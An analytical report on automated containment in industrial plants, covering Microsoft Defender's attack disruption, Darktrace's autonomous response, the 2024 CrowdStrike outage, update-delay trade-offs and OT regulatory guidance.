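Microsoft and the British security company Darktrace both sell software that can cut off accounts and computers without waiting for a person to approve it. Microsoft's product contains the accounts and machines involved in an attack once it has enough evidence that one is under way. Darktrace's product learns how each device normally behaves and blocks activity that departs from that pattern, often starting with a single connection. Most published figures on how well these products work come from the companies themselves.

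### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender is a family of products that monitor computers, logins, email and cloud applications. According to Microsoft, Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines related alerts from these products into one incident, identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls, and contains them. The feature's models include boosted decision trees, as in CanCal, along with neural networks, graph models and small language models.

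Microsoft gives the timing of one case at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. At 09:23:20, two detection engines flagged the computer. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, 14 more to start it, and 12 to isolate the computer, for a total of 128 seconds. However, the user had opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker had at least a minute and perhaps most of an hour before the first alert.

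Microsoft requires at least 99% confidence for containment, meaning the detectors' precision on real customer data. Before releasing a new detector widely, Microsoft tests it in an audit mode, which presumably records what the detector would have done without letting it act. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) says that Defender for Endpoint, the part that runs on computers, acts only above 99.99% confidence and disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average. These are all company figures, and the two percentages may measure different things. An owner should plan with the lower one, which would allow 1 mistaken action in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

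The 99% figure is an average over all of Microsoft's customers, so precision in plants could be below the 80% threshold for cutting off a controller in the plant in the worked example. Suppose the feature acts 1,000 times in a year and 10 of those actions are mistakes. If plants account for 28 of the actions and 8 of the mistakes, because their maintenance tools look like attack tools, precision in plants is 20 in 28, or 71%. That would justify isolating an operator screen but not a controller.

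Precision also measures only whether there was an attack, so it doesn't show whether the response did more good than harm. If Defender isolates a compromised operator screen and the plant has to stop, the action still counts as a true positive.

### Accounts, computers and critical servers

Defender can disable an account or contain it. Disabling the account where the company manages its logins prevents anyone from using it anywhere. According to jeffreyappel.nl, a practitioner's blog, when an account is contained, computers running Defender block the account's attempts to log in over the network, open shared files or use remote desktop. Containment also ends remote desktop sessions that are already open.

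Defender can likewise either contain a computer or isolate it. When Defender contains a computer, other computers running Defender stop communicating with it. When Defender isolates a computer, that computer blocks nearly all its own traffic but keeps its connection to security services. Automatic isolation is newer, and for now Microsoft limits it to workstations and to a fixed period.

Microsoft uses a more limited form of containment for critical servers. A domain controller, the server that checks logins, is a very attractive target but a very bad machine to disconnect. Microsoft says that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks run by a human operator, and that in more than 35% a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes how containment works for domain controllers and for the servers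 that assign network addresses or look them up. It blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using and leaves the rest running.

Defender also accepts weaker signals on critical servers. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that these servers have less routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be real. Microsoft says this let it disrupt attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered a response, and that another 40% were incidents it would previously have missed. The reasoning is sound if less routine activity does make an alert more likely to indicate an attack. It would be a mistake to require less certainty just because a machine is important, since a wrong action there usually does more harm.

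In an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer, an intruder trying to spread Akira ransomware took over an administrator's account, logged in to a domain controller and created two more administrator accounts. When the intruder tried to run the ransomware on the domain controller, Defender contained the first account, one of the new ones and the intruder's device. The intruder then logged in with the remaining account and started encrypting other computers over the network. Defender contained that account and partly contained the domain controller, thereby blocking the encryption on the targeted computers running Defender.

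In Microsoft's account, the intruder may have obtained the administrator's password from machines without Defender, which are common in plants. AvivSharon describes a feature that identifies malicious network addresses belonging to unmanaged devices and has other computers block them. An unmanaged device might be a forgotten laptop in an office, but in a plant it might be an operator screen whose maker forbids extra software. If the SCADA server runs Defender, blocking that screen's address could stop the screen from receiving readings.

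### Exempting a machine and undoing an action

According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, an owner can exempt accounts, device groups and network addresses, though Microsoft advises against it. Each type is exempted separately, so exempting the dairy's operator screen doesn't exempt the account staff use on it. To switch the whole feature off, the customer has to open a support case.

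According to Microsoft, attack disruption can act without approval on devices in groups set to a "semi" automation level, even one at which all remediation actions require approval. A plant engineer could reasonably conclude from the level's description that nothing happens until somebody agrees, because Microsoft explains the exception elsewhere. Only the "no automated response" level exempts devices from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation for the group.

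Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff can release a contained machine or re-enable an account, which takes a few clicks in the security console. The person at the operator screen probably doesn't have access to that console, though, so the delay comes from reaching somebody who does and convincing them that the machine is safe. Microsoft also warns that the scripts some companies run to re-enable active employees' disabled accounts could restore an account during an attack.

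### Darktrace's graded response

Darktrace's software learns a baseline, which the company calls a pattern of life, for each device and for groups of similar devices. When a device departs from it, the software can choose among several responses, which Darktrace describes roughly as follows:

- block one kind of connection, such as file sharing
- allow only what is normal for the device, or for its group
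- block all its incoming or outgoing traffic
- quarantine it entirely

Darktrace reports a ransomware case in which its software used two of these responses. One second after detecting the attack, the software blocked the infected device's unusual connections for five minutes, which stopped the encryption after four files. Darktrace says it then quarantined the device for 24 hours. A plant could tolerate the first response on almost any machine, but losing its only operator screen for 24 hours would be a serious outage.

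Allowing only normal behaviour is promising for plants because their traffic is so regular. The dairy's operator screen could keep reading the temperature every second while the software blocked it from opening files on other machines. But the software could also block emergency repairs, because they fall outside normal behaviour. If the pasteuriser's program fails, an engineer may need to load a backup from a spare laptop, which the baseline probably doesn't include. The failure itself may also have produced the anomalies that triggered the blocking.

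Customers can restrict the response to certain hours, devices or events. They can also use human-confirmation mode, in which the software proposes an action and waits for approval. Darktrace describes an attack in the early hours on the network of a customer using this mode. The malware, XorDDoS, uses infected machines to flood others with traffic. Probably nobody was awake to approve the response, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace says autonomous mode would have prevented it entirely. That is plausible, but a company that sells autonomous response is unlikely to publish cases where confirmation prevented a mistake.

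For OT, Darktrace monitors copied traffic from a mirror port or tap. The company says that security and production staff can agree in advance on which actions to permit, and that the response can work through the plant's existing firewalls. Darktrace's *OT security capabilities* advertises autonomous containment, while its FAQ recommends passive monitoring for OT because even brief disruptions can affect safety. These are compatible if the software only monitors traffic inside the plant and takes action at its edge.

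There has been one outside test. Cambridge Network's *Independent technical evaluation from Technology Advancement Center* carries Darktrace's announcement that a US facility, created in partnership with US Cyber Command, tested its product in IT and OT for two months. According to the announcement, the testers used five exploits and the product detected 100% of anomalous behaviour. With so few exploits, a detector that catches only 55% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five. The announcement also gives no false alarm rate, which matters more for deciding whether to let the software act.

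Microsoft's closest equivalent is the case of a customer that ran Defender on some domain controllers and a competitor's product on others. DorFenigshtein reports that an attacker encrypted the machines running the competitor's product but not those running Defender. The comparison is useful because it comes from a real attack on one company, but Microsoft chose which case to publish.

### What each response can break

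The table ranks six responses by the harm they would usually do in a plant. The times are rough estimates for cases where somebody with the necessary access is available.

| Response | What an operator may lose | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Attention | Nothing to reverse |
| Block a process | One program and any unsaved work | Seconds to minutes |
| Disable an account | The ability to log in, on every machine that uses the account | Minutes |
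| Isolate a computer | Everything the computer does over the network | Minutes |
| Close the link between office and plant | New orders, remote support, reports to the office | Minutes, then hours to clear the backlog |
| Stop the process | Production and any product that spoils | Hours to days |

Which containment action does the least harm can vary from plant to plant. If the blocked process is the SCADA software, the operator loses the whole display. Disabling one account can be worse than isolating one computer if every screen in the control room uses that account. Closing the link between the plant and the office affects far more machines than isolating the only operator screen, but it may do less harm if the plant can run without the office for a day.

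The security company Trend Micro warns in its manual that some responses on critical computers could obstruct key operations, and recommends excluding those computers from such responses. Microsoft says it has also added a way to limit which remote response actions can be used on critical Windows systems.

### An isolated operator screen

Suppose the dairy has one operator screen, and its line pasteurises 10,000 litres of milk an hour. At 2:00 a.m., a supplier's technician connects to the screen and runs a script that resembles a password-stealing tool. Two detectors flag the script, and the software isolates the screen at 2:02.

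The PLC still holds the milk at 72 °C, but the operator can no longer see that. The screen may show an error or, worse, keep showing the last temperature it received. The operator can't change the target temperature either, so at 2:07 they stop the line and phone the security company. An analyst spends half an hour confirming that the technician was genuine, then releases the screen from containment. Milk has been standing in the pipes by then, so staff have to clean the line before restarting it at 5:00.

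An analyst released the screen from isolation in a few seconds, but the dairy lost nearly three hours and 29,000 litres of production. The loss would have been about the same if the technician had been a real intruder, and might have been justified only if the intruder would have done more damage than the isolation.

Microsoft restricts automatic isolation to workstations, but an operator screen is often an ordinary Windows workstation, so it can be isolated automatically unless someone has exempted it. The restriction makes more sense in an office, where a server usually matters to more people than a workstation does.

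Containing the screen might do less harm than isolating it. Containment depends on other machines running Defender, and the PLC doesn't run it, so a screen that reads directly from the PLC would presumably keep its readings. A screen that gets its readings from a SCADA server running Defender would lose them.

The owner could also allow some traffic during isolation, since Microsoft lets customers define exceptions. An exception for the PLC would preserve the operator's view, but an intruder who had taken over the screen could use the same connection to change the temperature. A firewall between the screen and the PLC that decodes Modbus could allow commands that read values and block those that change them. The operator could then see the process but not control it, which is usually enough to finish a batch or stop in an orderly way. A second screen with its own account would be simpler,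 provided the software can't isolate both.

### Faster intruders

The main argument for accepting such risks is that people respond too slowly. In a case Microsoft describes, attackers tried to encrypt computers over the network about half an hour after their activity began, but Defender had already contained the account they were using. They tried again later that day with other accounts. At the large Polish plant, no analyst could have isolated more than 100 machines one by one in time.

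Human analysts sometimes keep up with an attack, as ThreatDown's did when one spread from a US water plant in November 2026. But ThreatDown's customer was paying for a monitoring service, and a small utility with nobody on duty at night can't expect the same result.

The need for speed also varies during an intrusion. Encryption takes minutes, whereas exploring a network has usually taken days, so an alert about a strange login can often wait until an analyst has phoned the employee. It makes sense to let software stop encryption automatically and leave most early alerts to people, as long as they act on them. Staff at the large Polish plant had months to respond.

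AI could weaken this distinction. It can take over much of the exploring, in which an intruder reads what each machine does and decides where to go next, although it can't make a disk write faster. One data-theft group in 2026 already needed no more than a business day. If attackers can explore a network overnight, staff can no longer leave an 8:00 p.m. alert until morning, and the case for automatic action extends to much earlier and more ambiguous signs.

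It is less clear how much AI has sped up attacks on industry. Darktrace says that generative AI is significantly accelerating attacks, but it offers no measurement. A language model probably wrote the wiper used in the December 2025 attack on a Polish manufacturer. This is evidence that attackers use AI against industrial companies, but not that it makes them faster. An owner who buys a response system for the next ten years should still plan for faster intruders, because attackers will have newer models in that time.

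### Provoking the response on purpose

An attacker who knows how a plant's security software responds to threats could trigger that response deliberately. Login systems have long had the same problem, because one that locks an account after several wrong passwords lets anyone who knows the username lock out its owner. In the dairy, an intruder with access to the operator screen could run a well-known attack tool there so that the security software causes the loss of view.

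High precision doesn't protect against this, because the software would be detecting a real attack. Requiring alerts from two detectors doesn't help much either, since the attacker can set off both.

An attacker would often gain little by deliberately triggering the software. Someone who can run programs on the operator screen could probably encrypt it anyway, and triggering the software reveals their presence. The danger is greatest when the automatic response can disrupt systems the attacker can't reach. For example, an intruder with access to only one office laptop could stop the dairy if any sign of ransomware in the office automatically closed the link to the plant and the plant couldn't run without that link. The intruder could do this repeatedly and demand money to stop.

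An owner can test for this by assuming that an attacker will trigger each automatic action at the worst possible moment. An action is safe to automate if the plant could cope with that, even if the detector is mediocre. A more accurate detector doesn't make the other actions safe to automate.

Limits on the response help, but attackers can exploit those too. Suppose the software may isolate only one of the dairy's two screens without approval. An intruder could provoke it into isolating the first, then attack the second while the software waits for approval. The limit is probably still worth having, since losing one screen is much better than losing both, but someone must then be available to respond quickly if the second is attacked.

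### Staff who stop checking

Darktrace says that many customers start in human-confirmation mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. A few weeks can show that the software doesn't constantly interrupt normal work, but they reveal very little about rare events. A plant that is attacked once in ten years has less than a 1% chance of being attacked during a four-week trial, and the trial will probably also miss the yearly maintenance.

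Requiring a person to approve each action doesn't always make containment safer. If 99 of every 100 proposed actions are correct, an analyst who approves them all will nearly always be right and will gradually have less reason to check. Approval then delays the response without catching the incorrect action. People may also investigate less when they believe the software has already dealt with the problem. QNET's parent company says its analysts can now step in knowing that the situation is under control, which is useful if they then find out how the attacker got in.

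Someone still has to investigate an isolation before its time limit expires, because automatic release will reconnect an intruder nobody has removed. If the software isolated a screen by mistake at night, the same release gives the operator their view back even if no analyst answers the phone.

Owners can address this objection through practice. They can insert harmless test attacks, including some where the right answer is to refuse the proposed action, and measure how many the analysts get right. Operators also need to practise working without a screen, because faulty security software can disable one, as CrowdStrike's update did on a huge scale in July 2024.

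### Closing the link between office and plant

In many plants, the best candidate for automatic action is closing the connection between the office and plant networks. Most attacks start on the office side, and the operator screens, SCADA server and controllers can still communicate with one another when the connection is closed. Suppose closing it for an hour by mistake costs the dairy $50,000, and closing it promptly in a real attack saves $2.5 million. By the same formula, closing it is worthwhile once the probability of a real attack reaches about 2%, compared with 50% for isolating the operator screen.

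Those figures assume that the dairy can run on its own. Its site servers would need to hold the next day's orders and label designs, and staff would need a way to log in that doesn't depend on the office. Colonial apparently couldn't separate its systems without stopping the pipeline, so an automatic rule would have caused the same shutdown sooner.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, recommends this kind of independence. It advises owners to divide OT networks into zones that can sustain their critical functions with little outside help. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the network, and the system keeps checking each one. CISA takes its definition of OT from NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3), by Stouffer, Pease and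 colleagues, and describes its own advice as aligned with that guide.

CISA also considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office-style zero trust throughout OT. Owners should decide how much risk they accept and set clear escalation procedures for cases where a security control could affect availability or safety. CISA insists that operators must be able to get in during an emergency. It suggests documented procedures and possibly "break-glass" accounts, which the company reserves for emergencies and audits strictly.

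An emergency account is useless if automatic containment can disable it along with the others, so the owner would have to exempt it, which makes it very valuable to an intruder. Strict auditing and a short lifespan reduce the risk. CISA's advice to keep the plant's login system separate from the office's helps more, because disabling a stolen office account then can't lock an operator out of the plant.

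CISA wants owners to put changes to zero-trust policies through the same formal review as other changes to the plant, involving engineers, safety staff and operators. A preapproved containment rule should go through that review too, since it is a decision to change the plant's network at an unknown future time. The dairy's staff might let the software close the link at any time for up to an hour and isolate a screen only if another one is working, but never let it act on the controllers. They would also decide who may reopen the link and how to reach that person at night.

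It is hard to tell how many plant owners allow even this much. Darktrace says that 85% of its customers use detection and autonomous response together, but that figure covers all its customers, and those who have the feature may not let it act in a plant. The caution that Alahmadi and colleagues found among security teams suggests that many plant owners don't allow it.

Closing the link also works best before the intruder has crossed it. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, the attackers came in through a private cellular network, so closing the office connection would not have kept them out. If ransomware is already on the dairy's SCADA server with a timer running, cutting the connection won't stop it and may also cut off the analysts who could have stopped it. The rule therefore has to close every route into the plant except a narrow one for security monitoring, which staff should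 test in advance.

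## CrowdStrike, July 2024: an outage caused by a detector's update

Security software can also stop a computer by crashing it. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, the EDR product of the US security company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attack or false alarm was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

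The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Computers at a plant that had set Falcon only to raise alerts would presumably have crashed too, so restricting a detector's responses does not protect against this kind of failure.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, receives two kinds of update. New versions contain program code and learned models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules to respond to new attack techniques without changing the code. The faulty file contained rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another.

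CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a sensor version from February 2024. The definition of this type of rule listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the sensor never looked that value up. One of the two rules sent on 19 July required a specific value there. When Windows next notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and reached an invalid memory address.

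The error crashed the whole computer because it occurred in a Falcon driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. In an ordinary program, such an error usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake:

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
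| Stress test in March | The test rule matched any value |
| Validation of each new file | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Four earlier rules, sent in March and April | They had wildcards too, so they worked |

Three of these five checks had the same gap, so they did not provide five separate layers of protection. The earlier successes also gave CrowdStrike the confidence to release the new rules. It then sent the file to all its customers at once, without trying it on a small group first.

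CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others already had it on disk. Falcon's driver loads early during startup so that it can catch malware that also starts early. A crashed computer therefore restarted, read the same file and crashed again, presumably before it could download a replacement. Staff had to go to each machine, restart it by hand and delete the file.

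### Why the lesson applies to learned models

The faulty file contained handwritten rules, not a learned model. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) calls the rules "behavioral heuristics" and describes them as separate from Falcon's AI. CrowdStrike released its learned models in new sensor versions, which it tested on its own computers and then with early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. In July 2024, they were therefore better protected against a bad update to the models than against a bad update to the rules.

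A model update can still fail in the same way, because a model is also data that other code reads. If a model requires 21 measurements and the code supplies 20, the same crash could occur.

A model can also fail without crashing anything. Suppose a supplier retrains its detector, and the new version scores the dairy's SCADA software above the action threshold. If the supplier sends that version to every customer overnight, every plant with the same SCADA software could suffer spurious containment by morning. The supplier or a customer would have to run the model on normal activity from such a plant to find the problem, because checking the file's format would not reveal it.

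### Airlines, hospitals and emergency lines

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. It expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews, according to Fortune (2024). Delta says that more than half of its IT systems run Windows, and that staff had to repair each affected system by hand and then wait for the applications to synchronise. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2024), Microsoft's lawyer replied that Delta's key system probably didn't run on Windows, and asked why other airlines had recovered faster. The companies were arguing about blame, so neither account is neutral. But Delta's point about synchronising would apply to a plant, where the historian, the scheduling system and the SCADA server must have matching records of what is in each tank.

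The best measurements of the outage's effects come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospitals' internet services before, during and after the outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. At least 239 of the affected services related directly to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48.

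Some services would have failed that day anyway, and the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) notes a separate failure of Microsoft's cloud the day before. These failures probably explain little of the total, because one of the two scanning methods recorded 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks. The scans can't show whether any patient came to harm.

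Emergency dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland wrote down callers' details by hand, and some emergency lines in Alaska and Ohio failed completely, according to CIS's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. CIS, a nonprofit that supports state and local governments, also cites an estimate of $700 million for repairs worldwide, or about $82.50 for each of the 8.5 million machines, excluding lost business. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

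### What happened to plants

There is much less evidence about industrial plants. Tully and colleagues mention that some factories and ports shut down briefly. Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart (2024) report in *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* that no electric utility had a physical impact and few had an IT impact.

Utilities probably escaped the outage because most of their control-room computers didn't run Falcon or had no connection to CrowdStrike's servers. A commentator at Energy Central instead credits the US grid rules, which require utilities to have a process for testing new detection patterns before installing them, and says utilities didn't allow automatic updates. But CrowdStrike let customers delay new sensor versions and gave them much less control over the rule files, so a control-room computer that ran Falcon and could reach the servers would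 probably have received the faulty file. The rules may still deserve some credit, since they give utilities a reason to keep control systems off automatic update services.

The commentator adds that control centres have fully redundant backups. Redundancy helps with most failures, but it is a weak defence against this one.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several machines that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose the dairy has two operator screens and each is out of service for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will be out together for one hour in a million, or about an hour per century. Now suppose that 10% of each screen's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a bad update. If *q* is the chance that one screen is down and *β* is the share of downtime with a common cause, then

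P(both down) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* at 0.001 and *β* at 0.1, this comes to about 1 in 10,000, or nearly an hour a year. A third screen with the same software would barely reduce it, because the first term would stay the same. Only reducing *β* would lower it substantially.

Delta said its backups had this problem. Autismit Wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike* reports Delta's claims that 60% of its mission-critical systems, including backups, run on Windows, and that staff had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand.

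A fault that disables many sites at once also overwhelms the repair staff. If a water utility has 40 unstaffed pumping stations and two technicians, and each visit takes an hour, the last station will be back after 20 hours. The utility's recovery plan may assume one hour, because its stations normally fail one at a time. Outside contractors may be unavailable, since their other customers have the same fault at the same time.

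### Four remedies and their costs

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group first, watches for crashes or a jump in alerts, and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A staged rollout also delays new protection for most customers.

Staged rollout works less well for unusual machines. If 1 computer in 10,000 runs the dairy's SCADA software, a first group of 1,000 random computers has only about a 10% chance of including one. The supplier could see no problems in that group and still crash every computer running that software later.

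The dairy therefore needs some control of its own over when new rules reach its machines. It could let office laptops take them immediately, give them to one operator screen a day later, and update the second screen only after the first has run normally and restarted. Somebody has to watch the first screen and stop the rollout if that screen fails. If updates to the second screen need a person's approval, somebody also has to remember to give it, or its rules will gradually go out of date.

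A copy of the plant allows more thorough testing. It needs a computer with the same version of Windows, the same SCADA software and a spare or simulated controller, so the dairy would pay for extra equipment, licences and staff time. Almost any test on a running machine would have exposed the July fault within minutes. A rarer fault could go undetected on the copy, as the July fault did in CrowdStrike's own stress test on a variety of operating systems.

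The last remedy is to run different security software on some machines, so that one bad update doesn't crash them all. Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which didn't use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations, according to Fortune (2024). They avoided this fault by using other suppliers rather than by mixing products, and a bad update from one of those suppliers might have hit them just as hard. Suppose each product independently has a 5% chance each year of an update that crashes its machines. If both of the dairy's screens run the same product, the chance of losing both is 5%. Running a different product on each raises the chance of losing at least one screen to nearly 10%, but it cuts the chance that both products fail in the same year to 0.25%, and they would rarely fail on the same day.

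The dairy would have to pay for two contracts and train staff on both products. An attacker could also look for the machines with the weaker product, as may have happened to the Microsoft customer that ran two products on its domain controllers. Both products would still depend on Windows, so a fault in Windows could stop both screens.

### How long to wait

Plants often test a change for weeks and install it at the next maintenance stop. Detection rules can lose much of their value in that time, and CrowdStrike (2024) defends regular updates as the way security products adapt quickly to new threats. However, a plant can get most of the benefit of delaying an update within the first day or so.

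The invented plant with 400 computers faces one attack in ten years. Stopping it would save $5 million, so a detector that could do so is worth up to $500,000 a year. Suppose 10% of attacks can be detected only with rules from the last 30 days, spread evenly over those days. Each day of delay in installing updates then costs about $1,700 a year in missed attacks. Suppose also that a bad update arrives once in ten years and costs $2 million, and that other customers expose 90% of bad updates within a day, 98% within a week and 99% within a month.

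| Delay | Yearly cost if 10% of attacks need recent rules | Yearly cost if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 day | $22,000 | $28,000 |
| 7 days | $16,000 | $62,000 |
| 30 days | $52,000 | $252,000 |

If attackers change their methods slowly, delaying updates by a week is slightly better than delaying them by a day. If attackers change quickly, a day is clearly best, and waiting a month is worse than not waiting at all. The inputs are guesses, but the general pattern should hold if bad updates are usually discovered quickly. In July 2024, a two-hour delay would have been enough to avoid the faulty update.

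Delaying updates depends on other customers installing them first. If everyone waits a day, the fault appears a day later, so the supplier still has to stage its rollout. The plant also needs a way to install rules immediately when an attack is spreading among similar plants.

Some updates can wait longer than others. A list of addresses that attackers are using this week soon goes out of date, but encryption looks much the same from year to year. CanCal, for example, stopped nearly all the attacks in a test with ransomware newer than its training data. An owner could reasonably test a new model that detects encryption for several weeks, while installing new address lists within hours.

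### Moving security software out of the kernel

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also introduced staged rollout for rule files and hired two outside firms to review its code. Customers can now control rule-file updates through policies for groups of machines, according to IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams?* (2025). The article also cites an analyst at the research firm Forrester who has seen many customers prioritize staggered rollouts and testing.

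Microsoft's response goes further, because it could limit the damage from undiscovered faults. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary programs do. Microsoft released it for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to the company's *What's next*, Windows now notifies a security product of file and process activity, which the product can have Windows block. If the product crashes, the rest of the computer should keep running. Windows also has mechanisms to recover from startup problems caused by a product or rule, the kind of problem that made the 2024 outage so slow to repair.

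Before the release, experts quoted in a Channel Dive article warned that security software outside the kernel would run more slowly, would be easier for malware to tamper with, and might detect a malicious process too late to stop it. The release may partly address the delay, since products can block activity through Windows. Tampering matters for ransomware because intruders already try to disable EDR. Moving the detector out of the kernel may still be worthwhile for an operator screen, because the operator can still see the industrial process if the detector crashes. Somebody would have to notice, though, that the screen had lost its protection.

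The change will take time to reach plants. Falcon is due to support the new system in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also plans to offer it as a preview in Defender. CrowdStrike says the system will "augment" its protection in the kernel, so Falcon will probably keep a driver there that a bad file could crash. The system is for Windows 11, but some of the operator screens attacked in Poland ran Windows 10, and plants often keep such machines for many years. A faulty update can still crash those Windows 10 machines.

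## The 2025 joint guidance and the EU AI Act: what assurance must show

Delaying updates protects a plant against a broken detector, but an owner also needs reason to trust a working one before letting it act unattended. No US or EU regulator appears to have set a limit on how often a detector may wrongly cut off part of a plant. The closest official texts are the 2025 joint guidance from nine government agencies, which is voluntary, and the EU AI Act, which probably does not cover most ransomware detectors. Owners therefore have to build most of the case for trusting a detector themselves, using drills, trials and simple statistics.

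### What the nine agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security agency, with seven partner agencies, published guidance on AI in OT. Several of its recommendations apply directly to detectors, though much of the guidance concerns other uses of AI, such as predicting when a generator will need repair.

The joint guidance says owners should find out when a system is likely to fail, how many false positives and missed events to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events. This last comparison is the right one, but the agencies don't suggest an acceptable result. Their example business case, for an imaginary company with a generator, sets numerical targets for network load, downtime and maintenance costs, but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare".

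The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine, summarises this as having a human in the loop for critical decisions. It is debatable whether closing the link between office and plant counts as active control, since this sends no command to a valve or pump, and CISA lists autonomous defence of IT and OT among the possible uses of AI on company networks. Isolating the dairy's operator screen comes closer because the operator loses control of the process, and stopping a PLC clearly counts.

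The agencies also prefer pushing data out of the OT network to giving an AI system standing access inward, and they recommend one-way transfers for data that must reach business networks. A monitor that reads copied traffic fits this approach well, but software that isolates an operator screen does not, because it must be able to command a machine inside the plant. An intruder who took over that software could use the same access. Software that closes the link needs access only to the firewall at the plant's edge, which is another reason to automate that action first.

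A supplier may run its model in the cloud. If the detector responds to an attack by closing the link that carries the plant's data to the model, it loses that data just when staff want to know whether the attack is over. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on site without a continuous internet connection.

The strongest warning is about large language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can produce plausible but false statements, and their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same evidence might lead to a closure one time and not the next. The warning still seems sensible for decisions that could injure someone. Models have improved a great deal since the agencies wrote it, and engineers can reduce the randomness, but there is no agreed way to show that a model is reliable enough.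 Using a language model to explain an alert to an analyst is less risky if the analyst checks the explanation.

Testing should start on purpose-built test equipment, move to realistic systems with real controllers attached, and only then reach the working plant. Owners should also set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems when performance drops. In the dairy, the software might go back to only raising alerts while the firewall keeps enforcing a manually written list of permitted connections.

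The joint guidance is voluntary. Its outside contributors included the security suppliers Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, along with BP and some Australian infrastructure operators. The suppliers don't seem to have weakened the advice on human control, which discourages some uses of a feature that Darktrace sells. The lack of numerical limits suits them, but the agencies may simply have judged that no single number would fit sites as different as a dam and a dairy.

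### Which detectors the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to manage risks, document accuracy, build in logging and design for human oversight. People must be able to override or stop the system, but they need not approve every action. One high-risk category is safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

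Under Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the category further. A system counts only if the organisation using it is one that a member state has formally identified as critical. The gas category excludes oil pipelines, so a European equivalent of Colonial would fall outside it. So would the dairy, because food production isn't on the list. (AI safety components built into machines, such as a bottling line, come under separate machinery rules.)

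For a water utility that its government has identified as critical, the draft suggests roughly these answers:

| Detector | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint software that stops encryption on a server | Not high-risk | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Network monitor that alerts staff | Not high-risk | The Commission gives a similar monitor for power grids as an example |
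| Software that closes the office–plant link | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is cybersecurity, and the pumps keep running |
| Process detector that stops a pump at dangerous pressures | Probably high-risk | It directly protects people and equipment |
| Network detector that stops pumps when it finds an intruder | Disputable | Its purpose is cybersecurity, but it acts on the process |

The detector in the last row is the difficult case. The argument for not treating it as a safety component starts from its purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety function by what the supplier intends the component to do, and this supplier intends the detector to stop intruders. The European Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which presumably includes attackers. One of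 its examples of a pure cybersecurity product is a honeypot, or decoy system, that identifies and neutralises threats in real time, so acting automatically is not enough to make a product a safety component.

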